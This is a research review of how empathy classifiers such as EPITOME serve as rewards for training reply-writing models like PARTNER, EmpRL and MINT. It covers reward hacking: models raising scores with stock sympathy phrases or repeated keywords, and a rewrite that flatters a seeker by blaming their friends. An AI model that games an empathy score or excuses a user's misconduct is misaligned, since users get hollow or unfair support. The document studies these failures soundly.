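These results have limited implications for users who have behaved badly. None of the inserted phrases takes anyone's side. "I'm sorry" and "What happened?" suit a person at fault as well as one who was wronged. The contexts were irrelevant to the phrases and had no moral content, so the experiment shows that the classifier's scores depend little on whether sympathy fits the conversation. It doesn't show that the classifier would score endorsement above acknowledgment, or Reply A above Reply B.

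A classifier that uses only the reply can still pick up some information about conduct, because the reply may mention it. Reply C, for example, contains the words "Screaming at her in front of her kids was still unfair". The classifier could learn to give such sentences lower scores, for instance if critical replies in the training data tended to be cold, but without using the message it could not learn to do so only when the criticism was undeserved.

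### Tests since 2025

The EPITOME classifier is still in use. *RE-LLM* (2026), which describes a system that responds to spoken messages, measures empathy with EPITOME's published RoBERTa model. For their 2025 comparison, Lahnala and colleagues retrained models on EPITOME's tasks and included the seeker's post in the input, but they didn't test whether the models used the post.

The most direct recent test is in Jisun's (2026) *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, a study of whether altering a language model's internal activity makes its replies more empathetic. Jisun retrained EPITOME's classifier on the Reddit data and checked that it could tell replies to 40 emotional prompts from replies to 40 neutral ones. The score for emotional reactions separated the two groups by 3.5, 3.1 and 4.8 standard deviations for replies from three language models. When Jisun replaced every prompt with the same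 placeholder text, so that only the replies differed, the separations were similar, at 3.6, 3.1 and 4.5.

The classifier worked just as well without the prompt. Jisun took this as reassurance that it was measuring the reply and not just detecting an emotional prompt, which was reasonable to want in that study. The same result is worrying for a reward, because the classifier didn't need the message being answered. But the test only compared averages for two very different groups of replies. Removing the prompt may have changed individual scores, and the prompt might matter more when messages differ subtly.

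The classifier also cuts off each input after 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. The message about the sister fits within that limit, but if the user had spent 200 words on her sister's lateness before admitting that she screamed, the admission would not have reached the classifier. A long reply that sympathises first and names the fault afterwards would likewise lose its second half.

Jisun found another weakness in the score for interpretations, the mechanism that should depend most on the seeker's message. Among 617 test replies, the retrained classifier never predicted the weak level. Jisun also wrote 16 pairs of replies with the same warm opening and ending but different middles, where one reply named what the seeker was going through and the other gave a general acknowledgment. The specific reply scored higher in 11 pairs, by an average of 0.12 on the scale from 0 to 2, which could easily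 be chance. The pairs were few and all by one writer, but they give no sign that the classifier reliably rewards replies for understanding the particular seeker.

Newer evaluators have not had a comparable test. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, trained several on about 45,000 texts drawn from conversations and from written reactions to news stories. They had people rate different replies to the same question and checked whether each evaluator ranked the replies the same way. Their five-level classifier matched people's ranking 91% of the time when comparing an empathetic reply with a short neutral one, but only 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing, when the two replies were similar in length and content.

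Shi and colleagues compared replies to the same question because people used very different standards when rating a single reply but tended to agree on which of two was more empathetic. However, an evaluator could rank every pair correctly without seeing the question, since it is the same for both replies, so the comparison doesn't test whether evaluators use it. Shi and colleagues leave for future work whether their evaluators recognise appropriate understanding or only surface warmth.

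A language model prompted to judge empathy can at least be given the whole conversation. *SENSE-7* (2025), a study of how users perceive empathy in longer conversations with AI, reports that a model detected the empathy users perceived much more accurately when its prompt included conversational context. But a user who has behaved badly may well perceive more empathy in a reply that excuses them, and a judge could use the context to predict that reaction.

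*AEQ-Bench* (Luo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the right design. It gave models that process speech the same recorded sentence with different written backgrounds, and measured whether they changed their replies to suit. For example, "Then just give him some money" could concern a struggling relative or a political candidate. However, this tests the model that writes replies, not a scorer that grades a fixed reply. The criteria for a supportive reply also include non-judgmental language, so a judge that took full account of the context might still mark Reply C down.

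None of these studies varies what the user did while keeping the reply the same, and no published test appears to have done so. Jisun includes an example, for another purpose, that suggests what such a test might find. The prompt was "My sibling won't talk to me after our argument last year", which doesn't say who was to blame. One reply included "it's not your fault", and another said "it's okay to feel hurt". A language-model judge gave the two nearly identical ratings. This is a single pair, and the replies differ in other ways, but the judge evidently didn't penalise the first reply for clearing the user of blame without any basis in the message.

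### The missing test

The experiment needs two messages that differ only in the user's conduct. The first could be the original, in which the user screamed at her sister. The second could begin "I quietly asked my sister to text me next time because she was late again" and then continue as the original does. Reply A, which takes the user's side, and Reply B, which only sympathises, both make sense after either message.

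The researcher would score both replies after both messages. The useful number is the gap between them,

gap = score of Reply A − score of Reply B,

because training methods such as GRPO compare replies to the same message. Suppose the classifier took 0.3 off every reply whenever the user had screamed. The group's average would fall by 0.3 as well, each reply's advantage would stay the same, and the policy would learn nothing from the difference. Conduct has to change the gap between replies before it can change what the model learns to prefer.

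The table shows four possible results, with invented numbers.

| Gap after screaming | Gap after asking quietly | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Conduct makes no difference, and the score doesn't favour endorsement |
| +0.2 | +0.2 | Conduct makes no difference, and the score favours endorsing everyone |
| −0.2 | +0.2 | The score favours endorsement only for the user who behaved well |
| +0.2 | 0 | The score favours endorsement only for the user who behaved badly |

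The last row is possible, though it may look unlikely. Annotators might be especially moved by replies that absolve somebody who feels guilty, and a classifier that did use the message could learn this from their labels.

Reply C provides a check on the method. After the second message, it falsely accuses the user of screaming, so any scorer that takes the message into account should give it a lower score there. If the score doesn't drop, the scorer has failed to detect a plain falsehood, and there is little point in testing whether it can distinguish degrees of blame.

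The researcher would need a few hundred quarrels, with each message also reworded in ways that leave the conduct unchanged, to measure how much the scores move because of wording alone. The conduct should come early in the message so that a length limit doesn't cut it off. Human annotators should label the same pairs under the classifier's own rubric. EPITOME's form has no question about conduct, so the annotators' labels may not change with the conduct either. In that case a better classifier wouldn't help, and the designer would have to change what the annotators are asked.

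## How was an empathy classifier used to train a model that rewrites replies?

A classifier can supply a reward even if it makes little use of the seeker's message. In *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021) used EPITOME's classifier to train PARTNER, a model that takes a seeker's post on TalkLife and a supporter's draft reply, and returns an edited draft meant to express more empathy. In the paper's opening example, a seeker can't cope with part of their bipolar disorder, and the supporter has written "Don't worry! Try to relax. Anyone you can talk to?" The edited reply replaces "Don't worry!" with "Being manic is no fun. It's scary!" and a sentence of sympathy. The rest stays the same.

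Training a rewriting model directly would require thousands of weak replies paired with experts' improved versions. Because expert time is scarce, the researchers collected only 180 such pairs, from six graduate students in clinical psychology, and kept them for evaluation. For training, they ran the empathy classifier on every reply in 3.33 million TalkLife exchanges about mental health. They used the classifier to select the first training examples for their rewriting model, PARTNER, to provide the main part of its reward, and later to evaluate its rewrites.

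### How PARTNER edits a draft

PARTNER processes two neighbouring sentences of a reply at a time, along with the seeker's post. It first selects one of six options: inserting a new sentence before, between or after the two, replacing either one, or stopping. Unless it stops, it then generates the new sentence word by word, or deletes an old one by replacing it with nothing.

Suppose a supporter has drafted Reply D to the user who screamed at her sister: "You shouldn't have screamed at her in front of her children. Apologise." PARTNER can insert a sentence before, between or after these two, replace either one, or leave the draft alone. It could therefore add sympathy before the criticism, as the supporter might hope, or replace the criticism with sympathy.

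The model that makes both decisions started as DialoGPT, a version of the language model GPT-2 that other researchers had trained on Reddit conversations. DialoGPT could generate replies but hadn't been trained to edit them, so Sharma and colleagues gave it a warm start, meaning a round of ordinary training on examples before reinforcement learning. To make the examples, they found replies containing a sentence that the classifier scored at 2 or more, deleted that sentence, and trained the model to restore it. If a supporter had written "That must be terrifying. Have you called your doctor?", they would delete the first sentence and train the model to add it back.

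This method produces a very large number of examples with little effort, and the restored sentences come from real supporters. But the sentences were checked only by the classifier, so the model also learned from any warmly worded ones in which a supporter had misjudged what was troubling a seeker.

### The reward and its weights

After the warm start, PARTNER's edits earned a reward with four parts:

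r = 1.0 r_e + 10.0 r_f + 0.1 r_c + 0.1 r_m.

- **Empathy, r_e**, is the classifier's total for the rewritten reply minus its total for the draft.
- **Fluency, r_f**, is the average probability that GPT-2 gives to each word of the rewrite (a geometric mean). It equals 1 divided by the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each point.
- **Coherence, r_c**, is the probability that the new sentence belongs with the sentences in the window, according to a second classifier. Sharma and colleagues trained that classifier to distinguish two sentences from the same reply from two sentences written to different seekers.
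- **Specificity, r_m**, is half the log-probability of the reply given the post, plus half the log-probability of the post given the reply. The second half penalises stock replies, because nobody could guess what a seeker wrote from "I understand how you feel".

The researchers chose the weights of the reward's four parts by trying 0.1, 1 and 10 for each. Fluency has a weight of 10, but PARTNER's rewrites had an average perplexity of 7.36, so r_f was only about 0.14 and contributed about 1.4 to the reward.

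Two sentences that PARTNER might insert at the start of Reply D show how the parts trade off. "She may need some time to calm down" fits the draft well but scores 0 under EPITOME's rubric. "I'm so sorry, that must be very painful" could score 2 for emotional reaction and 2 for interpretation. Apart from the weights, the numbers below are invented, and they assume that the sympathetic sentence is worse in every other respect.

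| Part | Plain sentence | Sympathetic sentence | Weight | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0 | 4 | 1.0 | +4.00 |
| Fluency | 1/7.2 = 0.139 | 1/8.0 = 0.125 | 10.0 | −0.14 |
| Coherence | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| Specificity | −60 | −63 | 0.1 | −0.30 |
| Total | | | | +3.51 |

The sympathetic sentence easily gets the higher reward. Coherence can change the reward by at most 0.1, since r_c is a probability and its weight is 0.1. That limit applies even to the paper's own example of incoherence, a reply that commiserates over a lost job and then adds "Congrats on your job promotion". Losing all fluency would lower a rewrite's reward by only about 1.4 points, less than it could gain by moving one mechanism from absent to strong. The specificity term can change the reward more, because log-probabilities have no lower limit and, in the formula as printed, they are summed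 over the words of the reply.

The reward does not depend on whether the seeker behaved well or whether the new sentence describes the seeker's situation correctly. Replacing "You shouldn't have screamed" with the sympathetic sentence would also earn the four empathy points, because the criticism had earned none. Whether PARTNER kept the criticism would depend on the smaller reward terms and on what it had learned during the warm start.

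### Learning from the reward

Sharma and colleagues trained PARTNER with REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy-gradient methods. PARTNER samples an edit, the edit earns a reward r, and the algorithm subtracts a baseline b, which is the average of the previous 100 rewards. The loss to minimise is

J = −(r − b) × (log p_position + log p_sentence),

where the two probabilities are those that PARTNER gave to the position it chose and to the sentence it wrote. If b is 1.9 and an edit earns 3.2, the update makes both choices more probable. If the edit earns 1.0, the update makes them less probable. Training ran for 20,000 steps with 16 examples in each, or 320,000 examples in all.

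This baseline averages rewards across different posts, whereas GRPO compares several replies to the same message. An edit can therefore beat the average only because the draft was poor and easy to improve. This makes single updates noisy, but over many samples the policy still moves towards the edits that score best for a given post.

The reward measures the gain in empathy score over the draft. Because the draft's score is fixed before PARTNER edits it, the edit with the largest gain is always the one with the highest final score. The empathy term therefore doesn't favor modest corrections, and it rewards any increase in the score up to the maximum of 6.

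### What the training achieved

The table compares the full system with versions that each lack one part. The last column gives each system's BLEU score against the 180 expert rewrites. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share.

| Version | Change in empathy score | Perplexity | Coherence | Similarity to experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARTNER | +1.64 | 7.36 | 0.303 | 0.139 |
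| Without the coherence reward | +1.61 | 7.28 | 0.301 | 0.134 |
| Without the specificity reward | +1.61 | 7.33 | 0.308 | 0.130 |
| Warm start only | +0.75 | 7.19 | 0.294 | 0.128 |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the gain in empathy score with little loss of fluency, but it made the rewrites somewhat less varied. The two rewards with the smallest weights had little effect, as expected. Removing the coherence reward barely changed coherence.

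The +1.64 comes from the same classifier whose score PARTNER was trained to raise, using 320,000 examples, so it shows that the optimisation worked but not how much of the gain a reader would notice. BLEU similarity to the experts' rewrites, which doesn't depend on the classifier, rose by only about 9%, while the empathy gain rose by 119%. BLEU is a crude measure, since two good rewrites can share very few words, but the contrast is a reason to look for human judgments.

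Sharma and colleagues asked six graduate students in clinical psychology to compare pairs of rewrites and choose the more empathetic, the more fluent and the more specific, with 50 to 100 examples for each system. The students preferred PARTNER to four other systems on empathy and specificity, but found plain DialoGPT more fluent. According to a later paper by the team, they chose PARTNER in over 65% of the empathy comparisons. They chose it only about 55% of the time over the versions without the coherence or specificity rewards.

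Judges preferred the experts' rewrites to PARTNER's 80 to 90% of the time on all three questions. In the remaining cases, the expert had typically left the draft unchanged and PARTNER had added something. The expert may have missed a chance to show empathy. Or the expert may have thought the draft was right for that seeker, and the judge, who had to pick the "more empathic" reply, picked the one with more sympathy. The judges were not asked which reply would help more, or which was fairer to the people the seeker was describing.

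### A rewrite that shifts the blame

Sharma and colleagues printed three of PARTNER's rewrites in full, and one of them gets the seeker's problem backwards. The seeker writes that they overthink everything their friends say, disregard praise, take negative remarks personally and are "sick of being so paranoid". The supporter's draft is "I understand completely. I feel the same way." PARTNER adds an opening sentence that blames the friends. It begins "It's hard when you're with such people" and later includes the words "they are being like that to you".

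The rewrite blames the friends for a problem that the seeker had attributed to their own reactions. Somebody who is trying to stop suspecting their friends now has a stranger telling them that the suspicion is justified. Flattery usually means agreeing with whatever the user says, but this rewrite endorses the seeker by contradicting their account and implying that they are not the problem. A check for excessive agreement would probably miss it.

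Nothing in the reward would have discouraged this sentence. EPITOME credits a guess about the seeker's experience whether or not the guess is right. The specificity term may even have favoured the sentence, because a reply that mentions difficult people makes a post about friends' negative remarks easier to predict. But "It's hard when your own mind turns on you" would earn the same credit for interpretation without misreading the post. The sentence may also have added few empathy points, since "I feel the same way" in the draft probably already scored a 2 for interpretation.

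So the example doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the shift in blame. PARTNER was a small model by current standards and may have misread the post. It may also have learned in the warm start that sympathetic sentences on TalkLife are often about other people's cruelty. The warm-start model's rewrite of the same post would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include it. PARTNER's other two printed rewrites don't blame anyone, and three hand-picked examples can't show how often the problem occurs.

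### The HAILEY trial

The team later put an improved PARTNER inside a writing assistant called HAILEY and tested it in a randomised trial, reported in *Human–AI collaboration enables more empathic conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2023). They recruited 300 TalkLife supporters and asked each to reply to ten old posts outside the platform, excluding posts about suicide and self-harm. In the trial, 139 people could use HAILEY and 161 wrote alone.

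HAILEY suggested edits to a supporter's draft, and the supporter could accept them with a click, rephrase them or ignore them. For a seeker whose job was becoming more stressful, it suggested replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" and adding "Have you tried talking to your boss?" Among the supporters whose usage the researchers analyzed, only 2.6% consulted HAILEY for every post and used its suggestions every time, and about 22% never consulted it.

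The researchers measured empathy by scoring every reply with EPITOME's classifier and by having 50 other TalkLife users read pairs of replies to the same post, one from each group, and choose the more empathetic.

| Measure | With HAILEY | Alone | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier score, everyone | 1.77 | 1.48 | 0.24 |
| Classifier score, people who found writing hard | 1.74 | 1.25 | 0.43 |
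| Classifier score, people who did not | 1.79 | 1.60 | 0.15 |
| Readers' preference (the rest were ties) | 46.8% | 37.4% | |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and a value of 0.24 is a small effect. The difference looks larger as a percentage, at 19.6% overall and 38.9% for people who found writing hard. HAILEY seems mainly to have helped these people reach everyone else's level. The result for this group is weaker evidence than the overall one, because they reported their difficulty after the task, when HAILEY's help could already have changed their answers. The significance tests also treat the 3,000 replies as independent, although each person wrote ten, so the very small p-values overstate the certainty.

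The trial probably understates the benefit in one respect, because both groups first took a short course on empathy based on EPITOME's three mechanisms, with "This must be terrifying" among the examples. People writing alone therefore knew roughly what would score well with the classifier. Earlier replies to the same posts on TalkLife had an average score of only 1.11.

The readers' preference is the more valuable result, since PARTNER's training never used it. However, the readers were third parties judging expressed empathy. The seekers had written their posts between 2012 and 2020 and never saw the new replies, so the trial couldn't measure whether they felt better understood. Sharma and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by recruiting readers from TalkLife, who might seek support there themselves. Some participants complained that HAILEY kept assuming they had been through the same thing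 as the seeker. One would expect this when the reward is higher for replies that express shared experience, whether or not the experience is real.

The supplement to the trial's preprint, *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022), reports two further comparisons. In the first, PARTNER wrote replies without a human. These replies scored 2.10 on the classifier, compared with 1.77 for people using HAILEY, but readers' preference for them was about the same (48.2% against 46.9%, a difference that could easily be chance). Readers also thought only 36% of PARTNER's replies were written by a human, compared with 65% of the replies that people wrote with HAILEY. The earlier rise in classifier score from 1.48 to 1.77 had come with a clear lead in readers' preference, but this further rise of about the same size brought no clear gain.

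In the second comparison, 30 supporters saw no suggested sentences but could ask for the classifier's scores on their draft and then revise it. Their replies averaged 2.24, higher than PARTNER's own, yet readers preferred them less often than replies written with HAILEY, by 38% to 48%. Sharma and colleagues suggest that seeing the score led people to focus on raising it, and they call the overall effect ambiguous. The group was small, but these people understood the purpose of empathy and still seem to have done what reward hacking describes, raising the score without a matching gain in reader preference. A policy trained only on the score is probably more prone to this.

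Neither the trial nor the supplement reports how often seekers were at fault, or whether the suggestions took their side. The design offers some protection because a supporter can decline to send a suggestion like "they are being like that to you", whereas a chatbot trained on the same reward would send it straight to the user.

### Matching a human's level of empathy

If the problem is that the reward always favors more empathy, one remedy is to reward the right amount. Lee (2022) proposed a metric for this, DIFF-EPITOME, in *Does GPT-3 Generate Empathetic Dialogues?* According to the survey *Artificial Empathy Classification* (2023), it is the difference between a model's empathy scores and those of human replies. Ma, Zhang and colleagues used a similar idea as a reward in their system EmpRL, described in *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation*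 (2024, revised 2025).

EmpRL writes whole replies instead of editing drafts. Ma and colleagues first trained T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters, to imitate the listeners in EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of 24,850 conversations in which one person describes an emotional situation and another responds. They also trained three new classifiers on EPITOME's Reddit labels, one for each mechanism. These classifiers receive both the conversation and the reply, though earlier EPITOME classifiers made little use of the conversation.

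During reinforcement learning, T5 writes a reply to a conversation for which a human listener's reply already exists. The classifiers label the human reply as showing no, weak or strong empathy on each mechanism. The reward depends on how closely the model's reply matches those three levels:

R = exp(−(L₁ + L₂ + L₃)),

where each L is the cross-entropy for one mechanism, a penalty that grows as the classifier becomes less confident that the model's reply has the human's level. If the human levels count as fixed labels, the formula reduces to something simpler, the product of the three probabilities that the classifiers give to those levels.

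Suppose the human listener offered weak sympathy, no interpretation and no question. A similar reply from the model might get probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 for those levels, for a reward of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.65. An effusive reply with strong sympathy and a strong interpretation might get 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, for a reward of 0.009. PARTNER's empathy term would reverse the ranking, giving the effusive reply a total of 4 and the modest one a total of 1.

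Ma and colleagues maximised this reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Like REINFORCE with a baseline, PPO favours replies that do better than expected, but it learns to predict the expected reward and limits how much each update can change the policy. They also subtracted a penalty, with β set to 0.2, for drifting from the T5 model that learned from the human listeners. Without this penalty, the replies became steadily less fluent.

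The table shows several systems' average F1 scores for matching the human levels, and how empathetic three graduate students from the research team found the systems' replies to 100 conversations.

| System | Match with human levels | Rated empathy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| EmpRL | 69.4 | 3.73 |
| T5 without reinforcement learning | 65.7 | not rated |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 67.7 | 3.20 |
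| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 64.8 | 4.19 |
| CASE, an earlier empathetic dialogue model | 64.7 | 2.27 |

The empathy reward raised the match, as intended. When Ma and colleagues removed the empathy term but kept the reinforcement learning, the match fell to 65.9, about where it had started. As with PARTNER, the classifiers that supplied the reward also graded the results, so the 3.7-point gain over plain T5 is a gain on what the model was trained to optimize.

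The human ratings can't isolate the effect of the reward, because nobody rated T5 without reinforcement learning. EmpRL's lead over Llama 3 could come from the reward or from other differences between the two models. ChatGPT matched the human listeners' empathy levels slightly less well than plain T5 did, yet the raters gave it the highest mark for empathy. In direct comparisons with EmpRL, they preferred ChatGPT in 44% of cases and EmpRL in 10%. Agreement between the raters was only fair, and ChatGPT was a much larger model, but the raters evidently didn't judge empathy by how closely a model matched the human listeners' levels.

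Matching the human listener fixes a real fault in PARTNER's reward. A model gains nothing by piling sympathy, interpretation and questions into every reply, because the reward penalizes too much as heavily as too little. The right amount can also vary, since one listener will have answered with a question and another with a word of comfort. But if the listener was too cold or gushed, the reward trains the model to do the same.

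Human replies can also be unfair to someone outside the conversation, as one of the paper's examples shows. A speaker, who has done nothing wrong, complains that a neighbour was outside smoking with an aggressive dog, which kept the speaker from taking their own dogs out before work. The human listener answers, "I hate neighbors that have no class". The speaker then concedes that the neighbour usually times her cigarettes considerately, but the listener suggests a petition "to kick her out".

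The listener's hostility is more likely to reach the model through the earlier training, when T5 learned to reproduce the listeners' actual words, than through EmpRL's reward. The petition is pure advice, so it would score 0 on all three mechanisms under EPITOME's rubric. The reward would therefore favour any reply that also expresses no empathy, whether it recommends eviction or a friendly chat. ChatGPT suggested that the speaker talk to the neighbour and find a solution that works for both. Its reply would probably receive a lower reward because it opened with "That's frustrating", not because its advice was fairer. EmpRL's own reply, "We all have trouble with our neighbors", was milder than the human's.

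A designer could choose better references, such as counsellors' replies that acknowledge a feeling and also name a fault. The imitation stage would then train the model on candid replies, but the reward would still compare only the three levels. Suppose the counsellor had written Reply C to the user who screamed at her sister. A reply with the same warmth and the same question could say that the sister deserved it and match Reply C just as well.

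## Why do stock sympathy phrases score well, and can training prevent them?

A policy rewarded for EPITOME's levels can also earn the same credit by repeating the same words. Stock sympathy phrases, such as "I'm sorry to hear that", fit almost any message of distress. In the insertion test described earlier, such phrases earned empathy labels even in conversations about software. When Sharma and colleagues designed PARTNER, they wrote that a system could seem to solve their task by turning every reply into "That must have been really hard for you". Such replies would ignore what each seeker had written and, across millions of posts, make the forum's support much less varied.

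### Why a safe phrase beats a specific guess

Suppose a stock phrase scores 1.6 whatever the message. A specific guess, such as "You must be afraid she'll shut you out for good", scores 2.0 if it succeeds and 0.8 if it fails. (These numbers are invented.) The guess can fail because the scorer is a reader or simulated user who feels something else. It can also fail because a classifier doesn't recognise the unfamiliar wording as empathy, even though the guess is right. If p is the share of guesses that succeed, their average score is

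2.0p + 0.8(1 − p),

which exceeds 1.6 only when p is above two-thirds. Until the policy guesses that well, training favours the stock phrase.

A stock sympathy phrase is also easier to learn. The same words score well after a lost job, a sick cat or a quarrel, so updates from all these conversations strengthen them. A good guess about one quarrel is much less useful in the next conversation. Once every reply in a GRPO group contains the phrase, it no longer affects the comparison between them, so the comparison doesn't train the policy to drop it.

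Scoring replies one at a time hides repetition. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems*, imagine a program that answers every positive message with "I'm happy to hear that" and every negative one with "I'm sorry to hear that". Raters who each see a single exchange will all find the reply empathetic, relevant and fluent. Only someone who reads many replies together will notice the repetition, and a reward computed separately for each reply will miss it too.

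Human raters can also favour formulaic replies. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* describes a single sequence, starting with paraphrasing and validation and moving on to advice and information, that matched 83–90% of replies from three language models. Raters still rated these models' replies as more empathic than those by people with a background in psychology, with averages of 4.14 to 4.20 against 3.71. So replacing the classifier with human raters wouldn't necessarily remove the incentive to use a formula.

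### High scores with almost no variety

PARTNER's evaluation shows that near-identical replies can score well. Sharma and colleagues measured variety with distinct-1, the number of different words across all of a system's replies divided by the total number of words. A system that gave the same five-word reply to 10,000 posts would use five different words out of 50,000, so its distinct-1 would be 0.0001.

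| System | Change in empathy score | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|
| PARTNER | +1.64 | 0.0659 |
| MIME | +1.21 | 0.0031 |
| Latent-sequence model | +0.97 | 0.0001 |
| DialoGPT | +0.47 | 0.0382 |
| BART | −0.06 | 0.0722 |

Sharma and colleagues took the latent-sequence model, a general system for changing the style of a text, and trained it further on TalkLife exchanges with empathy scores. It raised the empathy score twice as much as DialoGPT did, but its replies had almost no variety. In two of the three printed examples, its whole reply is "I'm sorry to hear that." MIME, a dialogue model designed to mirror the user's emotion, raised the classifier's score even more. It replied to one seeker, "That is awful, i am sorry to hear that. I hope you feel better." When another seeker was afraid of having lost their only two best friends, MIME answered, "That is a good thing to do." BART, a language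 model trained on the same examples as PARTNER's warm start, wrote the most varied replies but slightly lowered the empathy score.

Human judges chose PARTNER's reply as more specific than the latent-sequence model's about 90% of the time, a difference the classifier did not detect.

Neither MIME nor the latent-sequence model was trained to maximise this classifier's score, so the table shows that stock replies score well, but not that a reward produced them. *A Multilingual Virtual Guide for Self-Attachment Technique* (2023) provides a better example of reward hacking. It used PPO to train a Chinese version of GPT-2 to rewrite sentences more empathetically. The reward included a classifier's raw score for "highly empathetic", along with terms for fluency and meaning. In a trial without a repetition penalty, the model raised its reward by repeating keywords and empathetic words. Unlike a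 probability, a raw score has no upper limit, which may have made repetition more rewarding.

### What reinforcement learning did to PARTNER's variety

PARTNER's replies became less varied, though they did not collapse into a few phrases. Distinct-1, the ratio of distinct words to total words, fell by 19%, from 0.0816 after the warm start to 0.0659 after reinforcement learning. The same ratio for pairs of neighbouring words fell by 10%, from 0.4238 to 0.3807. Longer replies would lower both ratios because common words recur, so some of the fall may reflect length.

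The reward already included a specificity term meant to prevent stock replies. Removing it hardly changed distinct-1, which was 0.0659 with the term and 0.0674 without it. The formula suggests that the term had little effect because only half of it penalises stock replies. The other half rewards replies that are likely given the post, and "I'm sorry to hear that" is likely after almost any sad post, so the two halves can work against each other. The term also had a small weight in the reward.

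### Stock phrases without an empathy reward

Lee and colleagues surveyed 21 empathetic dialogue systems and analysed the nine that had open code and were trained on EmpatheticDialogues. They gave each system 5,255 prompts and searched its replies for repeated sequences of words. Their program scored each sequence by its length times its frequency, replaced the highest-scoring one with a placeholder, and repeated this until no sequence occurred more than once. They then counted the different templates that remained.

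| Source of replies | Different templates | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5,201 | 99.0% |
| EmoCause | 4,795 | 91.2% |
| MIME | 4,719 | 89.8% |
| Original EmpatheticDialogues system | 2,614 | 49.7% |
| MoEL | 984 | 18.7% |
| KEMP | 925 | 17.6% |
| CEM | 795 | 15.1% |

CEM, published in 2021, reused each template more than six times on average. All nine systems also used less specific words than people did, as measured by how rarely each word occurs in the dataset.

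MIME looks varied here, although its distinct-1 in PARTNER's evaluation was very low. Distinct-1 measures the variety of words rather than of whole sentences, and a system can combine a small vocabulary into thousands of different sentences. MIME's replies began with only 17 different words, compared with 407 for people. The prompts also differed, since Sharma and colleagues ran MIME on TalkLife posts, which were unlike its training data.

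Most systems of this kind first learn by imitating human replies, so an empathy reward can't be the only source of stock phrases. A model trained to predict likely replies learns sentences that are likely after many different messages. Reinforcement learning then starts from a model that already uses these sentences, and the reward may make them more common.

Larger models trained with a different kind of reward may drift the same way. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to improve a simulated user's mood. They remark that versions trained to reply directly tended to settle on "safe, generic replies" such as "I'm here for you", while versions that wrote out their reasoning first were more varied. The model scored 13.3 on the simulated users' final mood before training. After training with PPO, the reasoning version scored 79.2 and the direct version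 61.7.

The remark is weak evidence that reasoning prevents stock phrases, because it isn't backed by a count of them. The prompts also differed in that only the direct version's asked for brief replies in everyday words. A language-model judge found that the direct PPO version had improved more than the reasoning version at offering practical, personalised suggestions, which is hard to reconcile with replies that are mostly generic reassurance.

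### Rewarding a change of approach

A model can avoid stock phrases and still follow a stock pattern, such as validating the user and then giving advice in every turn. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied this repetition in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* and designed a training method, MINT, to reduce it.

The researchers used a list of ten "tactics", or ways a sentence can respond to the person it addresses: advice, assistance, emotional expression, empowerment, information, paraphrasing, questioning, reappraisal (helping someone see their situation differently), self-disclosure and validation. A trained annotator labelled 3,164 sentences, and the researchers trained a language model to recognise each tactic. The model's average F1 was 0.80, but its F1 for reappraisal was only 0.59.

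They then measured how often a tactic used in one turn reappeared in the next. The rate was 0.50 to 0.56 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and 0.27 for human supporters. A standard measure of similarity in meaning gave nearly the same value for people and models, so it would not have shown the difference.

Some of this gap probably comes from reply length. The human replies averaged 21 words and two tactics. Someone who picked two of the ten tactics at random each time would reuse a given tactic in 20% of cases, while someone who picked five would reuse it in 50%. The previous turn also seems to matter, because the language models were much more likely to use a tactic if it had appeared there.

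Repetition may also put users off. In 69 conversations, people whose chatbot reused tactics more were less willing to use it again (a correlation of −0.29). But Zhan and colleagues tested eight correlations and only this one was significant, so it could be due to chance.

MINT trains a model with GRPO, using eight candidate replies to each message and a reward with two parts:

reward = empathy quality + novelty.

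The quality score comes from PsychoCounsel, a model that learned from more than 36,000 comparisons between counselling replies. Novelty measures how far the reply's mix of tactics departs from that of the previous turn. If C(k) is the share of tactic k in the current reply and P(k) its share in the previous one, then

novelty = the sum over all ten tactics of C(k) × log(C(k) / P(k)),

up to a maximum of 5. Before computing the shares, the researchers add 0.1 to the count of every tactic, which avoids dividing by zero.

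Suppose the previous reply had one sentence of validation and one of advice. A new reply with the same mix has a novelty of 0. A reply that keeps the validation but replaces the advice with a question has a novelty of 0.80, and one that replaces both with a paraphrase and a question has a novelty of 1.60. The researchers rescale both parts of the reward within each group of eight replies, so the best reply on each part gets 1 and the worst gets 0. They also penalize replies longer than 200 tokens.

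The experiment used two small models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and 315 turns from 50 conversations. A language-model judge rated each reply from 1 to 5 on six criteria. Replies scored higher for validating feelings, encouraging the user to say more and showing understanding, and lower for unsolicited advice, self-centredness and dismissiveness. Each table cell gives the result for the smaller model, then the larger one.

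| Method | Empathy | Tactic reuse | Words per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 3.60 / 3.75 | 0.51 / 0.57 | 70 / 75 |
| Prompt listing tactics already used | 3.89 / 3.78 | 0.40 / 0.40 | 66 / 73 |
| Trained on quality alone | 4.42 / 4.62 | 0.65 / 0.67 | 199 / 205 |
| MINT (quality and novelty) | 4.54 / 4.67 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 171 / 170 |
| Trained on quality and breadth | 3.56 / 3.49 | 0.86 / 0.86 | 241 / 197 |

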